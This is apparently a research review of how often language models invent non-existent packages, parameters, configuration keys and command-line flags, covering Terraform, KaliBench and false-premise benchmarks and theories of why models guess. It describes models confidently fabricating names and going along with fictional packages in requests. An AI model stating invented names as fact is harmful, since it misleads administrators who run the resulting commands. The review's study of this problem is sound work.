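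The judge also adds uncertainty. The researchers compared its verdicts with human verdicts for research and legal questions, where it checked individual claims against their sources. They reported no such comparison for programming, where it assessed each response as a whole. Model judges have made many mistakes on this kind of task, as the comparison with the Android reference showed, although web search should help.

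### Newer models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are now about a year old, and these rates can change within months. With reasoning off for both models, *HalluHard* flagged 50.3% of programming responses from GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 36.8% of those from GPT-5.2, released that December.

The newest study of invented parameters dates from July 2026, but the strongest model it tested was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, lists newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models from September 2026 and a Gemini 4 model from October. No one seems to have measured invented parameters in these models yet. Current models very likely invent fewer parameters than GPT-4o, but the published figures don't show how many fewer.

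In *Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), Dasu, Kundu and Tan tested more recent open models on a different problem. Users sometimes ask about something that doesn't exist, perhaps because another assistant or an unreliable web page gave them a false name. The study gave 17 models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. In one, the user asked how to load settings with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained how to install the package, listed configuration options and added a security tip.

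Many of the requests named a plausible but non-existent package, function, build flag or language feature. The smallest models, with up to 7 billion weights, accepted 88% of these, and models with 80 billion or more accepted 61%. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of correctly spelled fictional packages.

The count includes answers that warned the user the name might not exist and then used it anyway. The researchers supplied the false names, so these percentages measure how often a model accepts an invented name, not how often it invents one unprompted. The acceptance rate is more relevant to an administrator who asks how to use a setting that does not exist.

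### Package names

Researchers have better and more recent data on invented packages. A package is a bundle of code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In the main early study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

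In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five newer models, collecting 199,840 answers in April 2026. The rates ran from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 104 invented names appeared in all five models' answers. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so open models are no longer necessarily far behind. These figures are from a November 2026 revision, which replaced the rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and the 127 shared names reported in the first versions of the paper.

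The correction shows that a faulty reference list can inflate a rate. Churilov first used package lists from 2025, which lacked any package published between then and the experiment. The early versions also counted some correct code as invented. For example, a Python program can load the PyYAML package with `import yaml`, and a checker that looks for a package called `yaml` may wrongly report an error. Of the names Churilov removed from the shared list, 26 were mismatches of this kind.

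The models rank differently depending on whether the rate of invented packages is calculated per package named or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package but the lowest per answer, 2.15%, because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. Those answers did not help the user, but they also could not contain an invented package.

The rate at which models invent packages can't be used to estimate how often they invent parameters. A program may use one package and dozens of its parameters, and each parameter can be wrong even if the package is real. Whether a parameter exists also depends on the function and the version, while a package exists if it is in the registry.

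Invented packages are also more likely than invented parameters to match something real by accident. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a plausible guess may match a real package and pass a lookup. A function usually accepts a few dozen parameters at most. A stranger cannot simply add a parameter to Amazon's library, but anyone can turn an invented package into a real one by registering the name. This happened to 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data within about six months.

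In Churilov's experiment, 4.15% of Claude Haiku 4.5's Python answers named a package that did not exist, while the judge in *HalluHard* flagged 52.0% of its Python responses. *HalluHard*'s questions were harder and its judge looked for more kinds of error, so the gap does not measure invented parameters. But a model that rarely invents packages can still make many other mistakes about names and how to use them.

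### What each study counts

| Study | Models | What counts as an error | Counted per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 12, including GPT-4o | Call that does not fit the function's signature | Task | GPT-4o: 6.3% for common functions, 61.4% for rare ones |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 small open models | Invented or misused call | Call | 12.75% for public libraries, 85.25% for private code |
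| Maninger and colleagues, 2025 | Open models | Parameter the endpoint does not accept | Parameter | Up to 31% |
| Maninger and colleagues, 2026 | 24 open models | At least one such parameter | Task | 39% on the original tasks, 20% on tasks from GitHub |
| Miranda-Pena and colleagues | 3 small open models | Missing library feature or wrong data type | Response | 5.4–22.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, without search | Any invented package, function or parameter, or a false claim about a function | Response | 32.2% and 25.7% |
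| Dasu and colleagues | 17 open models | Going along with a false name in the request | Request | 88% for the smallest models, 61% for the largest |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16, commercial and open | Non-existent package | Package named | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones |
| Churilov | 5 from 2025–2026 | Non-existent package | Package named | 3.63–5.02% |

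## How often do models invent configuration keys and command-line flags?

The most detailed count for configuration files comes from a test of a 2024 model, and it combines invented names with misplaced ones. Researchers have tested much newer models on command-line flags, but they usually score the whole command. Their results show how often a command is wrong, which can be far more often than it contains a nonexistent flag.

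### GPT-4o's errors in Terraform

In the December 2025 study by Nekrasov and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote Terraform files for 458 descriptions from memory. Terraform rejected 288 of the files (62.9%). Another 46 passed its checks but did not build what the description specified, which left 124 correct files (27.1%). A typical rejected file had two errors, and the worst had 17.

The 774 errors break down as follows:

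| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Argument that Terraform does not accept there | 326 |
| Required argument missing | 140 |
| Block that Terraform does not accept there | 104 |
| Required block missing | 64 |
| Resource type that does not exist | 44 |
| Other, such as a missing file or a wrong value | 96 |

Only the unaccepted arguments, unaccepted blocks and non-existent resource types can be invented names. They account for 474 errors (61% of the total), an average of slightly more than one per file. The paper does not report how many files contained at least one.

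The count probably misses some invented names. If a resource type does not exist, Terraform has no schema for it and cannot check its arguments, so an invented resource type with ten invented arguments would count as one error.

### Did the rejected names ever exist?

Nekrasov and colleagues used the provider's changelog to separate outdated names from fabricated ones. They labelled 455 of the 474 names "hallucinated" and only 19 "deprecated":

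| Rejected name | Hallucinated | Deprecated |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 309 | 17 |
| Block | 102 | 2 |
| Resource type | 44 | 0 |

They conclude that GPT-4o's knowledge of removed names was fairly accurate and that most of the rejected names never existed. The first conclusion is plausible. The provider removes names only in major releases, and the last of these before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 came out in May 2023, so GPT-4o could have learned about the removals.

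The second half is much weaker because the test can't show that a name never existed. It counts a name as never documented unless a changelog entry for that name and resource type contains the word "deprecated".

These made-up entries show how the rule can go wrong:

```
* resource/aws_example: Add `retention` argument
* resource/aws_example: Remove `keep_days` argument
* resource/aws_example: `old_size` is deprecated, use `size`
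```

If a model put `retention` in the wrong block, the rule as printed would classify it as never documented, even though the changelog lists its addition. The rule would also classify `keep_days`, a stale name, as never documented, and `size`, the current name, as deprecated. The first two errors inflate the count of hallucinated names. The third reduces it, but cannot have much effect on the count because the deprecated group has only 19 names.

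The misplaced `set_identifier` described earlier is probably one of these mistakes.

The 44 resource types are the most reliable part of the count, because a resource type cannot be in the wrong block. Some could still be real names, since Terraform also reports a non-existent resource type when a file declares a "data source", which looks up something that already exists, as a resource. At most 44 of the 458 files, or 9.6%, contained a resource type that does not exist.

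The true number of invented names is therefore between about 44 and 455. It is probably well above 44, which would be correct only if GPT-4o invented no arguments or blocks.

Nekrasov and colleagues had most of the data they needed to narrow this range, because they extracted the full schemas of the benchmark's 199 resource types for a later experiment. They could have identified the misplaced arguments by searching for each rejected argument in the rest of the resource's schema, and the stale ones by searching the schemas of older provider versions.

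Some of GPT-4o's files were outdated despite the low number of deprecated names. Terraform accepts a deprecated name until the provider removes it. Among the files that passed Terraform's checks but did not match the description, 10 of the 42 errors involved an outdated or deprecated resource. Such a file works today but may break at the next major upgrade.

### Newer models fail less often

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested three models on 186 tasks from an updated version of the same benchmark. With no documentation and only one attempt per task, GPT-4o wrote 76 files that failed validation, the newer GPT-5.4 wrote 28, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, wrote 144.

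*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (August 2026) covers more models but only 17 tasks, all involving file storage, encryption keys or private networks on Amazon's cloud. Each model wrote 510 files, because the researchers ran six versions of each prompt five times each. The paper calls one of the models "Claude Opus 4", but the identifier it lists is for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Study | Files | Failed validation |
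|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | *Security-First Evaluation* | 510 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Jouini | 186 | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Security-First Evaluation* | 510 | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Security-First Evaluation* | 510 | 21.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | *Security-First Evaluation* | 510 | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | Jouini | 186 | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | *Security-First Evaluation* | 510 | 51.2% |
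| CodeLlama 13B | *Security-First Evaluation* | 510 | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Jouini | 186 | 77.4% |
| Magicoder 7B | *Security-First Evaluation* | 510 | 78.8% |

The two results for GPT-5.4 are almost the same despite the different tasks. This may be a coincidence, since the choice of tasks and prompts can change the results a great deal. GPT-4o, for example, failed Terraform's checks on 62.9% of tasks in the study by Nekrasov and colleagues, but on 48.9% in Jouini's tests, which counted failures in both validation and the planning stage that follows.

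GPT-5.4 also leads GPT-4o partly because GPT-4o is older. Jouini used version 6 of the Amazon provider, which came out after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the data could not have shown which names that version removed.

Files with valid names could still be wrong. GPT-5.4 produced 28 files that passed Terraform's checks but did not meet the task's requirements, compared with 18 for GPT-4o, because more of GPT-5.4's files passed the checks.

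### How many of these failures are invented names?

Terraform's validation rejects any argument, block or resource type that is not in the schema, so only files that fail validation can contain an invented one. At most 15% of GPT-5.4's files therefore did, compared with at most 41% of GPT-4o's in Jouini's tests.

The real shares must be lower, because Terraform also rejects files with missing arguments, wrong values or broken syntax. The test itself may have caused some of the broken syntax, because Jouini limited each response to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, often a little shorter than a word), which could have cut off a long file before its closing brace. In *Security-First Evaluation*, CodeLlama 13B reached the token limit in 32.7% of its recorded responses.

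Jouini attributes Qwen's 144 failures mainly to invented schema names, but did not publish a breakdown of failures for any model's unaided runs. The paper does break down the failures in four other runs, in which the model had extra help. Jouini read the failed files and labelled each one whose main problem was a "self-defined property", a name outside the schema.

In the run closest to an unaided one, Qwen had a single worked example and no way to look anything up. It produced 102 failed files, and Jouini attributed 51 of them to self-defined properties. Of the 78 files that failed validation, at least 27 must have had some other main cause.

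At the other extreme, self-defined properties caused only 2 of GPT-4o's 29 failures when it had documentation and a repair loop. (The paper's introduction gives this share as 9%, but 2 of 29 is 6.9%.) Across all 186 tasks, self-defined properties caused 27% of Qwen's files to fail in the first case and 1% of GPT-4o's in the second. Both figures may include stale and misplaced names. Jouini did not analyze GPT-5.4's failures this way.

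*Security-First Evaluation* describes each model's typical failures but does not count them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly failed by referring to something the file never defined. For example, a file might use `aws_kms_key.logs` to encrypt its logs without defining that key. `aws_kms_key` is a real resource type and the user chooses the label `logs`, so the error is a missing definition, not an invented name.

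If "mostly" means more than half, and few files had both problems, fewer than about 7% of GPT-5.4's files and 10% of Claude Opus 4.5's contained an invented name. This is a rough estimate from a verbal description, but the best available for models of that generation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, WizardCoder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B failed mostly because they wrote for an older version of the provider, according to the paper. This seems to contradict the changelog analysis, which found few outdated names. The studies used different models and provider versions, so both could be right.

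The labels may also be unreliable. *Security-First Evaluation* gives a block called `versioning_configuration` inside `aws_s3_bucket`, the resource type for a storage bucket, as an example of outdated syntax. Older versions accepted a block called `versioning` there. The name `versioning_configuration` belongs to a newer resource type, `aws_s3_bucket_versioning`, so it is misplaced here. It would probably have counted as a hallucination under Nekrasov and colleagues' rule.

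The same paper suggests that asking for more settings can lead to more errors. The researchers wrote prompts at three levels of detail, from no mention of security to a list of specific security checks and the settings they require. Each model wrote 170 files per level. At least 150 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's files passed validation with the least detailed prompts, but only 106 did with the most detailed.

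The failures also varied from one attempt to the next. For each of the 102 combinations of task and prompt, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote at least one valid file in five attempts. If a setting is rejected, an administrator may therefore get a valid file by asking again.

### Command-line flags

The largest recent test of flags is KaliBench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 5,000 test questions about security tools, each answered with one command. In the hardest version, the model gets only the question and must choose both the tool and its arguments.

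The table shows the four strongest systems in that version. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and GLM-5.2 is an open model. "Other inputs" are values that the command identifies by their position, such as the file names in `dos2unix -n mac.txt unix3.txt`.

| System | Whole command correct | Right tool | Flags (F1) | Other inputs (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.8% | 92.5% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
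| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9% | 90.7% | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 55.8% | 91.3% | 82.4% | 63.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.3% | 86.3% | 75.3% | 51.3% |

These figures leave out questions a system did not answer. This matters most for Claude Opus 5, which answered only 73.5%, probably because of safety restrictions on hacking tools. If unanswered questions count as wrong, its score for whole commands falls to 44.0%.

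GPT-5.6-Sol got 38% of its commands wrong, but not necessarily by inventing flags, since a command also fails if the model picks a different tool, leaves out a flag or puts two file names in the wrong order. The newest models were better at flags than at other inputs. The 24 open-model configurations in the main test were worse at flags, averaging 45.1% on flags and 61.1% on other inputs.

The flag score does not isolate invented flags either. Suppose the correct command has the flags `-p` and `-o`, and the model writes `-p` and an invented flag, `--fast`. One of the model's two flags is correct, and the model included one of the two required flags, so the F1 score is 0.5. The score would be the same if `--fast` were a real flag that the user did not ask for.

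Models often get the flags wrong even when they pick the right tool. In another version of the test, the models chose from a list of 20 tools that included the correct one. The open models then picked the right tool 95.2% of the time on average, but their flag score rose only from 45.1% to 48.7%.

Li and colleagues describe several ways in which the models produced flags that do not exist, without saying how common each was:

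- They gave a tool a long flag, such as `--output`, when it has only short ones.
- They turned an ordinary input into a flag, as in `st --client`.
- They confused singular and plural, writing `--symlink` for `--symlinks`.
- They mixed up the long and short forms of a flag.

Li and colleagues have the manual for every tool, so they could look up each flag the models wrote, check by hand any that the manual doesn't list, and publish the rate of invented flags. The reference commands also need checking. The benchmark has one question about `nikto`, a program that scans web servers, and none of the 72 attempts at it was fully correct, even when the models had the manual. The reference answer or the scoring may be wrong.

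The paper's one figure for non-existent flags comes from the construction of the benchmark. Li and colleagues gave the manuals to Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, and asked it to write 10 to 13 questions and commands for each tool. In a sample they inspected, more than half of the commands had invented or misspelled options, such as `--silent` for `--silence`.

That rate is surprisingly high for a model that had the manual. The task may explain it, since a small tool may not have enough options for 10 different commands, and a model told to write 10 may invent some to reach that number. This is less likely to happen when a user asks for one command. The paper does not give its sample size.

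Benchmarks for Bash, the most common Linux shell, often measure something other than invented flags. *QuoteBench* (2026) uses 56 tasks to test whether a model can handle quotation marks, unusual file names and other text that the shell might misinterpret. It runs each program and checks the resulting files, so a program with an invented flag would probably fail, but so would one with a missing quotation mark.

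In the same study, between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed programs, depending on the model, finished with an exit code of zero, which normally signals success. Counting only commands that reported an error would have missed these failures, and could also miss invented flags.

### When the user supplies the false flag

Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models a set of impossible requests. One asked how to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, a fictional flag for the Rust compiler, `rustc`. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the flag existed.

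The response from gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, described the flag as unstable and requiring a "nightly" version of the compiler. It then gave installation commands and a table of possible problems and fixes. Real `rustc` flags that begin with `-Z` need a nightly version, so a reader who checked that detail would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest.

The researchers also wrote 91 requests that models could fulfil, by making small changes to the impossible ones. For example, they might replace a fictional package with a real one that does the same job. Across all models, 5% of responses to these requests contained invented material, compared with 54% of responses to the impossible requests. The impossible requests include unsolvable problems as well as false names, and the paper's text does not give a separate rate for flags. Still, the gap suggests that models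 are much more likely to invent material when a question contains a false name than when they are asked an ordinary question.

### Kubernetes, databases, network devices and PowerShell

*Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) reports on a model trained specifically to write Kubernetes configuration files. In the best run, 91.5% of the test files passed every check, and most of the remaining errors were schema violations.

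The paper's two examples of these errors involve real settings, not invented ones. In one, the model put `volumeMounts`, which attaches storage to a program, in the wrong part of the file. In the other, it left out `verbs`, a required setting that lists what a user may do. The results are also weak evidence about general assistants, which do not have this special training.

Nekrasov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 35% of the Kubernetes files that ChatGPT wrote had "configuration smells", which are signs of poor configuration. A file can have them even if every name in it is real.

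Database settings are harder to check in Terraform, because some of them are values and not arguments. This block, for example, sets the maximum number of connections to a database on Amazon's cloud:

```
parameter {
  name  = "max_connections"
  value = "200"
}
```

The schema contains `name` and `value`, but not the names of the database's own settings. A model could invent a setting, such as `name = "connection_ceiling"`, and the file would still pass validation. The validation rates above do not cover invented database settings, and none of these studies measured them separately.

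The closest figure for network equipment comes from the trade-fair chatbot described earlier, where 15% of the commands it ran failed because of syntax errors. This is roughly an upper limit on the share of invented commands, since a device would normally report an invented command as a syntax error. The chatbot used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

None of these studies gives a rate for PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell, and *QuoteBench* explicitly excludes it.

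### Support conversations

None of these studies measured how often an assistant invents a setting or flag in a real support conversation. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) comes closer than the tests of generated files, because it grades answers to questions about existing code. On average, the models hallucinated on 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 6 of 15 answers, while OpenAI's o3 had them in 10.

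These numbers do not measure how often models invent settings, because the graders counted any false statement about a project or library, such as a wrong explanation of what a real function does. There were also only 15 questions, so one answer changes a model's rate by almost 7 percentage points.

The wording of a question might matter in support, where people often write quickly and carelessly. Li and colleagues tested this on eight model configurations by rewriting the KaliBench questions. Informal wording lowered the average score, which combines the tool, flags and other inputs, by only 0.55 percentage points, while grammatical errors and missing words lowered it by 3.2 points.

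A product name or version missing from a question would probably do more harm than bad grammar. KaliBench cannot show this, because each of its questions had to state all the necessary details and have only one correct command.

Models may be less likely to go along with an impossible request when it is phrased as a support question. Dasu and colleagues found that models went along with 44% of impossible requests that began "Quick question, how do I", compared with 64% of those that asked for an example for internal documentation. Each request was phrased in only one way, so some of the difference could be due to the requests themselves, but the order stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request.

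## Why do models write names that do not exist?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model produces both real and invented flags through this process, which doesn't check names against the software unless the model has a tool for searching documentation or running commands.

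### Names built from regular parts

Most software names combine a few common words, so a model can easily write one that looks right. The flags for switching off certificate checks are a good example. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks the server's certificate, a file that proves the server's identity. Administrators sometimes turn the check off to reach a test server with a homemade certificate, although this also lets an attacker pose as the server. Four widely used programs have four different flags for it:

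| Program | Purpose | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| curl | Transfers data to and from web addresses | `--insecure` |
| wget | Downloads files | `--no-check-certificate` |
| AWS command line | Manages Amazon's cloud services | `--no-verify-ssl` |
| kubectl | Controls Kubernetes clusters | `--insecure-skip-tls-verify` |

(TLS is the current encryption standard. SSL is its predecessor, and many programs still use the old name.)

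These flags combine a negative or a warning (`no`, `skip`, `insecure`) with a verb (`check`, `verify`) and the thing to check (`certificate`, `ssl`, `tls`). A model that has learned this pattern can also write `--no-verify-certificate` or `--skip-tls-check`, which look reasonable but have never been curl flags.

A current model is unlikely to make this mistake with curl, because its training data contains a great many scripts with the right flag. The risk is greater with software that few people have written about. Suppose a user asks how to turn off certificate checks in `logfetch`, a made-up program, and the model has seen almost nothing about it. The probabilities might look like this:

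| Text so far | Possible next pieces |
|---|---|
| `logfetch --` | `no-` 45%, `insecure` 40%, `skip-` 15% |
| `logfetch --no-` | `verify-` 60%, `check-` 40% |
| `logfetch --no-verify-` | `ssl` 50%, `tls` 30%, `certificate` 20% |

A model that always picks the most likely next piece writes `--no-verify-ssl`. The probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 13.5%. If `insecure` always ends the name, `--insecure` has a probability of 40%, but the model never writes it because `no-` is slightly more likely as the first piece. The answer is worded just as confidently for a name with a 13.5% probability as for one with 99%.

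Models that reason before answering can draft a name and then discard it, but only if something indicates that the name may be wrong. An invented name that follows the usual naming pattern gives no such indication.

Guessing from the pattern sometimes works. Helm accepts kubectl's `--insecure-skip-tls-verify` when it downloads a package. For its connection to the cluster, it also has a longer flag that looks like a clumsy invention but is real, `--kube-insecure-skip-tls-verify`.

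### Facts that a model cannot work out

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the difference between a pattern and a particular fact central to their theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They contrast spelling, which follows regularities that appear throughout the training data, with birthdays, which follow none. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

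Their proof concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and it assumes that the text contains no errors. It turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues then prove that:

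error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are false. |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

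A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones misclassifies close to half of them. If false dates far outnumber true ones, the formula then gives an error rate near 100% when the model has to state a birthday. A model that has never seen a program's manual faces the same kind of problem in telling real flags from false ones.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from how often each fact appears in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that do not appear at all.

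The full version is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples with a fact that appears only once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/*m* is about half a percentage point. A flag may have only a dozen plausible spellings, and 2/12 is almost 17 points, which would cut a limit of 20% to about 3%. With a million training examples, the next term subtracts another 12 points, and the limit disappears. The theorem also assumes that the right answer is random, while flags partly follow conventions. It therefore can't give an error rate for flags, but it explains why models make more mistakes with rare names than with common ones. GPT-4o's much lower scores on rare cloud functions fit this explanation.

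Rarity is not the only cause. References to books and articles tend to appear many times, on personal pages, CVs and publishers' sites, yet models have often invented them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The same may be true of long lists of parameters, where one wrong character makes a name useless. Models can also repeat mistakes in their training data, such as a wrong flag in a forum post.

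### Why guessing pays

These limits apply to a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable, since a system could answer the questions in a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that guessing persists because developers compare models on tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

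"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which runs a software project's tests on a model's proposed change. A model that stops because it isn't sure of a parameter's name fails those tests, just as it would if it invented a wrong name, but a guess will sometimes be right.

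Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct can expect this score from guessing:

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Guessing beats "I don't know" when the result is above zero, which means that *p* must be greater than *L*/(1 + *L*):

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
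|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% |
| 1 point | 50% |
| 3 points | 75% |
| 9 points | 90% |

(The 2025 paper prints a cost of 2 points for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

If the 13.5% estimate for `logfetch --no-verify-ssl` is accurate, writing that flag scores 0.135 points on average when wrong answers lose no points. If a wrong answer loses one point, the average falls to −0.73, and the model should say that it doesn't know the flag.

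Kalai and colleagues tested whether ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from reducing hallucinations. They gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a check in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the check | Score with a one-point penalty, without → with the check |
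|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised every model's score when the scoring penalized mistakes.

The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. Without the check, all four models were still overconfident when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

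The experiment shows that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show that the tests caused the models to guess. Showing that would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing them. Developers seem able to change the behavior. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini. o4-mini was still slightly more accurate, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

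Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, notes that attempts that might fail can be useful in coding. An AI agent loses little by guessing a flag's name if it can run the command in a test environment and read the error message, but an administrator who pastes the same command into a live server may lose much more.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Its current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate", defined as:

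wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one, so a very accurate model can have a high rate.

At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but was not among the three models with the lowest rates. The benchmark also gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. The same kind of calculation gives an approximate breakdown for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose net score was 54:

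| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

All the figures in the table except the 68% and the 11% are estimates from rounded scores, so Fable 5.1's 69% could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%. When Fable 5.1 did not have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. The 69% is the share of those cases, not of all the questions, in which it answered wrongly.

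Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. Excluding partial answers, about 93% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were correct, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

Models have improved since Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, when all but three were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the newer scores understate the progress. But the rates cover all six subjects together, and Artificial Analysis does not publish a separate rate for settings or flags. The tendency to guess may be stronger or weaker for software names than the combined rates suggest.

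### A familiar name can suppress a refusal

A model's tendency to guess may also depend on whether it recognises what the user is asking about. In research published in 2025, Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it answered questions. The researchers found that the model declined by default and answered only when something inhibited that default.

Recognising a familiar name can lead a model to write one that does not exist. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes internal mechanisms that distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. When the model recognises a name, these mechanisms suppress its refusal to answer. They can misfire, so that the model tries to answer a question without knowing the answer. This could happen if it recognises a researcher's name but has not learned the titles of that person's papers.

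Ferrando and colleagues found signals similar to Claude's in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*. By changing these signals directly, researchers made the model refuse questions it could answer and invent details when it lacked the information. This shows that the signals affect the model's answers. The researchers tested only in English.

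The same thing may happen with software, but this is an inference. If recognising a well-known name such as Kubernetes, Git or Terraform suppresses a refusal, a model might answer a question about an obscure Terraform argument just because it recognises Terraform. It would then be more likely to invent a flag for a famous program than for one it had never come across.

The results for rare cloud functions are consistent with this explanation, since many functions in Amazon's famous library are little known. But the results would be the same if rarity alone caused the errors. A better test would be for researchers to ask the model about equally rare flags in famous and obscure programs, and count how often it declines to answer. Researchers with access to the model's internals could also check whether the program's name triggers the recognition signal.

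### Questions that assume a setting exists

Support questions often assume that a setting exists when it does not. A user may ask how to use a setting that another assistant made up, or which option makes a database read-only when the software has no such option. The correct answer, that the setting does not exist, is rare in training data. Manuals almost never list the flags a program lacks. People who name a flag in a question have usually seen it somewhere, so the replies in the training data usually treat it as real. A model that predicts a typical reply will therefore tend to treat an invented name as real too.

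This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the best evidence on false assumptions, which is Dasu and colleagues' benchmark of impossible programming requests. The benchmark became known for finding that models accepted fictional npm packages 98% of the time. That figure comes from the first version of the paper, which tested 12 models on 12 such requests. Only three of the 144 answers avoided the mistake. The current version tests 17 models and reports a rate of 94%.

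Models invent packages far less often when the question doesn't contain a false name. When Churilov gave newer models ordinary programming tasks, about 5% to 6% of the packages they named did not exist by the first count, and slightly fewer after a later correction. The comparison is rough because the models also differed, but the false name in the question probably explains most of the gap.

The first version also reported separate rates for other kinds of false name:

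| Request includes | Models that went along with it |
|---|---|
| Fictional npm package (JavaScript) | 98% |
| Fictional Rust package | 89% |
| Fictional build flag | 85% |
| Fictional Go package | 70% |
| Fictional Python module | 66% |
| Fictional Java class or function | 40% |
| Misspelled package name | 14% |

Of these figures, the 85% for build flags is the closest to invented settings. Build flags are options for a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

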